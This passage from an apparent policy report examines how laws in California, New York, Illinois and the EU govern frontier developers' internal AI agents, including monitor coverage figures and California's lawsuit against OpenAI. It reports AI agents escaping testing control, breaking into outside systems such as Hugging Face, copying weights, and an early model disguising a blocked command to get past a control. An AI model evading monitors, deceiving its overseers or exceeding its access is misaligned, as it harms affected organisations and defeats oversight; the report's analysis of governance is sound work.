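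So the claim depends mostly on the monitor's coverage and detection rate, which are the numbers a company is most likely to redact. Redacting them would be reasonable, because someone planning an attack could use them. The company might then report publicly only that coverage and detection were "high".

That would remove most of the information. With 94% coverage and 90% detection, the monitor has about an 85% chance of flagging any one attempt. If Model X had made three attempts, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.4%, compared with about 24% for a monitor with 75% coverage and 50% detection. A company might describe either monitor as good and truthfully report no flagged attempts, but that report would be strong evidence that there weren't any only if it came from the first monitor.

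Both calculations assume that attempts are spread evenly over the sessions and that real ones are about as easy to detect as planted ones. To judge these assumptions, an evaluator would need to see which sessions went unmonitored, design its own planted attempts and know whether Model X was monitoring itself.

A company could keep its exact numbers confidential and publish minimums instead, such as coverage of at least 90% and detection of at least 80%. An evaluator could confirm both figures, and the details of the gaps could go only to the board. Publishing the minimums would help an attacker very little, and it would give the public a claim that the next evaluator could disprove if it were false.

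## What the law requires and who enforces it

An evaluator who disproves a company's claim about its monitoring can publish the finding or take it to the board, but penalties require a law. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company that ignored its own risked little besides criticism. This changed in January 2026, when California began requiring the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

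A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework, to follow it, or to have adequate safeguards. A developer that publishes a framework promising to monitor 10% of its internal agents' sessions has met a duty to publish. If it then monitors only 5%, it has broken a duty to follow the framework. If it monitors the promised 10% and an agent does serious damage in an unmonitored session, the developer has still followed its framework, and only a duty to have adequate safeguards would cover that case.

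### California's SB 53

SB 53 contains the duties to publish a safety framework and to follow it. The enacted text, *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition depends on training, so it also covers companies that keep their models internal. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

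Nearly everything in SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

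The Hugging Face attack was a cyberattack by agents outside their developer's control, but the known damage was far below that scale. California could still argue that the tests created a risk of much worse harm.

#### What a framework must cover

A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Three are especially relevant to internal agents:

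- reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally"
- protecting unreleased model weights against tampering or transfer by people inside or outside the company
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"

SB 53 therefore covers much of what this report calls sabotage, at least when the possible harm is catastrophic. But the company only has to describe its approach and keep to it. It could write that senior staff review internal use on a case-by-case basis, without setting a threshold or a minimum for monitoring. The company must also explain in its framework its approach to using outside evaluators, but SB 53 doesn't require it to hire any.

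The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on SB 53's duty to comply. OpenAI responded that its own rule was ambiguous, which shows a weakness in this kind of law. A company that promises to monitor 95% of sessions breaks its framework if it monitors only 90%, while one that promises "appropriate" monitoring may comply even at 40%. SB 53 therefore encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer.

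Companies can also change their promises. They must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. So a weaker rule could be in force for a month before outsiders learn of it.

It is also debatable which document the law makes binding. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a compliance framework and a more detailed voluntary policy. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The attorney general could argue that this includes the voluntary policy, and the companies would presumably answer that it covers only the document they published to comply with the law.

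#### What the state learns about internal use

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that applies directly to models that may never be released to the public.

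The public doesn't see the summaries either. They are exempt from public records requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. Late changes to the bill also took risk assessments for internal models out of the public disclosure rules, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Some secrecy makes sense, because a list of gaps in a monitor would help an attacker. But the public learns far more about internal agents from Anthropic's voluntary risk reports than from this legal duty.

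SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new model, with a summary of the risk assessments, but only when they deploy the model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party for something other than developing or testing it. Anthropic could have used Mythos Preview internally for a year without having to publish such a report.

#### Incidents

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. For example, if a model copied its weights to an outside server but no one was injured, the incident wouldn't qualify under the provision on stolen weights.

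The remaining kind, which is the most relevant to control, covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The incident counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The early Mythos model that disguised a blocked command arguably used deception against a control. But Anthropic could reasonably have concluded that the episode didn't increase the risk of a catastrophe, in which case it wouldn't have had to report it.

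The company makes that judgement first. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they will rarely know about one inside a company. The 15 days run from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can report later than one that notices incidents quickly. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

#### False statements and redactions

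A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

The ban on false statements gives some legal weight to the checkable claims that evaluators want. A company would violate it by claiming to examine 94% of internal sessions under its framework when its staff knew the true figure was 75%. The ban could also encourage companies to publish no figures, to avoid the risk of publishing a false one.

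To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, developers can redact the documents they have to publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general could then ask for that version.

#### Employees who report problems

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for disclosing what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

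If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This demanding standard is probably the strongest part of the law.

But SB 53's protection applies only to disclosures made to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or fix the problem. METR is not on that list, so an engineer who told it about a broken monitor would have to look to other laws for protection. This limit could matter a good deal to employees after the October dismissals at OpenAI, which both sides linked to contact with outside organisations. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protection, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

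#### Penalties

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, making a prohibited statement, or failing to publish or report what the law requires. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and trivial for OpenAI or Google. The bad publicity from a proven violation would probably cost a developer more than the penalty, unless the state could count a long-running failure as many violations.

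The text gives no official the right to enter a developer's office and inspect its monitoring system. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted version has no such requirement. The attorney general can still investigate. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". To judge whether OpenAI kept its rule on High cyber capability, they would need to understand autonomy tests that OpenAI itself doesn't consider robust.

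### New York, Illinois and two Californian audit bills

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows SB 53 and requires developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a stricter deadline than SB 53's, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That seems a sensible place for the office, because bank supervisors are used to reading confidential accounts of how a company manages risk.

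Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California dropped. An audit could catch a company that describes a monitor it doesn't run. But as with the embedded assessments described earlier, its value will depend on how much access the auditor has. An auditor who only read policies and interviewed managers might have approved OpenAI's monitoring in June 2026 without learning that the company had left it off during cyber evaluations.

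The other problem with audits is finding auditors who are both competent and independent. Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 addressed this. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and its original version would have given developers with a certificate some protection against lawsuits. That protection might attract developers to the scheme, but they could then choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of conduct and independence. Such rules would be directly relevant to arrangements like Anthropic's with Accenture, where the evaluator also has other business with the developer.

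### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's rules come closest to requiring adequate safeguards. The AI Act has special requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. A company can't meet these duties just by following its own plan.

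The Code of Practice explains how to do this in more detail than the Act does, and a company can sign it to show how it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework that covers loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and may go ahead with a model only if the remaining risk is below that level. The chapter also treats a model as a possible insider threat and calls for protection against models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage, for example through sandboxes and checks for tampering in training data. The chapter is considerably more specific than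 SB 53, but the company still sets its own level of acceptable risk.

The signatory then sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report includes how the signatory uses the model to develop or oversee other models. Some incidents have much shorter deadlines than in California. For instance, the signatory has five days to send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights.

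The Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines that large could change what a company does, if the rules cover the model in question.

### Models that never reach the market

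The duties in EU law apply to providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, but it is unclear whether a company does this when only its own staff use the model.

There is a fairly strong case that the EU AI Act does not cover models used only inside the company that developed them. Placing a model on the market ordinarily means supplying it to someone else. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A company whose engineers work in San Francisco could also argue that it has not supplied anything in Europe.

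The argument that the duties cover internal models relies mainly on recital 97. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret an EU law but don't create duties by themselves. According to recital 97, the duties don't apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. By implication, an internal model that is essential to a product may be covered. The Commission's 2025 guidelines adopt this reading and list such use as an example of placing a model on the market.

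Suppose OpenAI never released a model but used it to write most of the code for ChatGPT, which it sells in Europe. On the Commission's reading, the model would probably be essential to the product, so the rules would apply. If OpenAI used the model only to explore ideas for next year's training runs, the link to a product would be much weaker. Most real use is likely to fall between these cases, because using a model to help train its successor is both research and work on a future product.

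The Commission's reading seems better for safety and is a reasonable interpretation of the recital. A court might still reject it, because a recital can't override the articles of the Act. No court appears to have decided the question.

There is little doubt that the rules apply to a model that is eventually released, but the timing of reports is still a problem. The Act calls for managing risk throughout a model's life, but under the Code the full report is due only around the time the model reaches the market. If staff have already been using the model for six weeks, as with Mythos Preview, the AI Office may learn the details after the riskiest period has passed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies both unclear scope and assessments made at a single point in time as problems, and adds that regulators know far less than companies do about internal systems.

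California's SB 53 has better scope than the EU's rules because it covers a model from the start of training. But it gives the state only a confidential summary and no standard for judging whether that summary is adequate. If developers start keeping their best models internal, as some employees told Axios they might, California will probably have a clearer right than the EU to know about those models, while the EU will have much stronger powers but may not be able to use them.

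### Which law imposes which duty

| Duty | Where it applies | Who can inspect or check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a plan | SB 53 in California, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | Anyone can read the plan |
| Follow the plan | SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Signatories of the EU Code also undertake to follow theirs | California's attorney general, by subpoena or lawsuit. New York's new office receives reports. The AI Office supervises in the EU |
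| Have adequate safeguards | The EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk. Possibly California's nuisance and unfair-competition law, if its lawsuit succeeds | The AI Office can demand documents and test models. A Californian court can order a company to hand over evidence |
| Undergo an independent audit | Illinois' SB 315, from 2028 | The auditor |
| No legal duty | The White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator the company engages |

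### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, it was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one under its public nuisance law. Neither claim is under SB 53, but that law could still be relevant because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, and a breach of another statute can count as one.

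The state has good reasons to prefer the older laws. The incident began in a test, so OpenAI's framework may not have required safeguards against misalignment, and a claim under SB 53 would lead to a dispute over the meaning of "large-scale internal deployment". The older laws don't depend on what OpenAI promised in its framework. They also let a judge order the company to change how it works, while SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks its framework.

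#### The unfair-competition claim

This claim is mainly about what OpenAI told people. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", and repeatedly claimed to use appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to stop models breaking out. The state says these statements misled customers and the public because OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that the claim also covers letting agents access other organisations' systems without permission.

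OpenAI has already admitted several of the facts, such as the missing monitors and the alert of 27 June. The state will find it harder to show that particular statements were misleading. For example, OpenAI's March figure of more than 99.9% may have been true of coding traffic, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI was watching nearly everything its agents did. The promise of "robust" safeguards is harder to prove false because it is vaguer.

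#### The public-nuisance claim

A public nuisance is something that harms or interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe training and testing put anyone with an internet-connected system at risk, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of such testing.

The nuisance claim comes closest in this case to arguing that OpenAI's safeguards had to be adequate, whatever it had promised. If it succeeded, a carefully vague framework would not protect a developer. But the court would have to treat a risk to everybody as a nuisance when the known intrusions affected a limited number of organisations. It would also have to decide what safe testing requires without a technical standard.

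According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. Without a description of each case, readers can conclude little from the number except that the Hugging Face incident was not the only one.

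At least one detail in the complaint doesn't match OpenAI's published account. The state writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July started the main investigation, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face. A trial could settle such differences.

#### What California wants

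The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. It also wants the company to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation proved against each defendant.

The total penalty would depend almost entirely on how the court counted violations. If it counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it instead counted one per defendant for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. Neither count is a prediction, but the range shows why OpenAI can't treat the case as minor just because the penalty per violation is $2,500. Court orders may matter more than the penalties, because a judge could require specific monitoring and have someone check it.

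The lawsuit could also produce information that SB 53 doesn't. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A judge can order a company to hand over internal documents and order its employees to testify. This process is slow, and much of the evidence might stay sealed, but it allows stronger inspection than anything in SB 53.

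#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

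The point about other companies is fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. The repairs are more relevant to what a judge should order now than to whether OpenAI broke the law in July. The two sides also contradict each other about OpenAI's cooperation, and the public can't judge that without seeing what the state asked for and what OpenAI sent.

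The lawsuit could make companies less open. OpenAI published much of the information that now helps the state, and its lawyers may advise it to publish less next time. California could reduce this risk by focusing on misleading claims and missing safeguards, and by treating prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

#### Other cases

Other states are investigating too. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after joining a coalition of states that had written to the company demanding transparency.

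Four days before California sued, several advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same consumer-protection law as the state's suit. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. That request is far more drastic than California's demand for safe testing, and a judge would probably be much more reluctant to grant it.

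### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary pledge. It sets no penalty for a company that signed it and never engages an outside auditor or evaluator.

Reuters reports that some federal lawmakers want to require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. A federal law could also weaken the state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

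For now, the accord's main legal effect may come from what companies say about it. A developer that falsely announced that an independent auditor had reviewed its internal controls could break California's rules on misleading statements, but one that never hired an auditor and said nothing probably wouldn't break any law.
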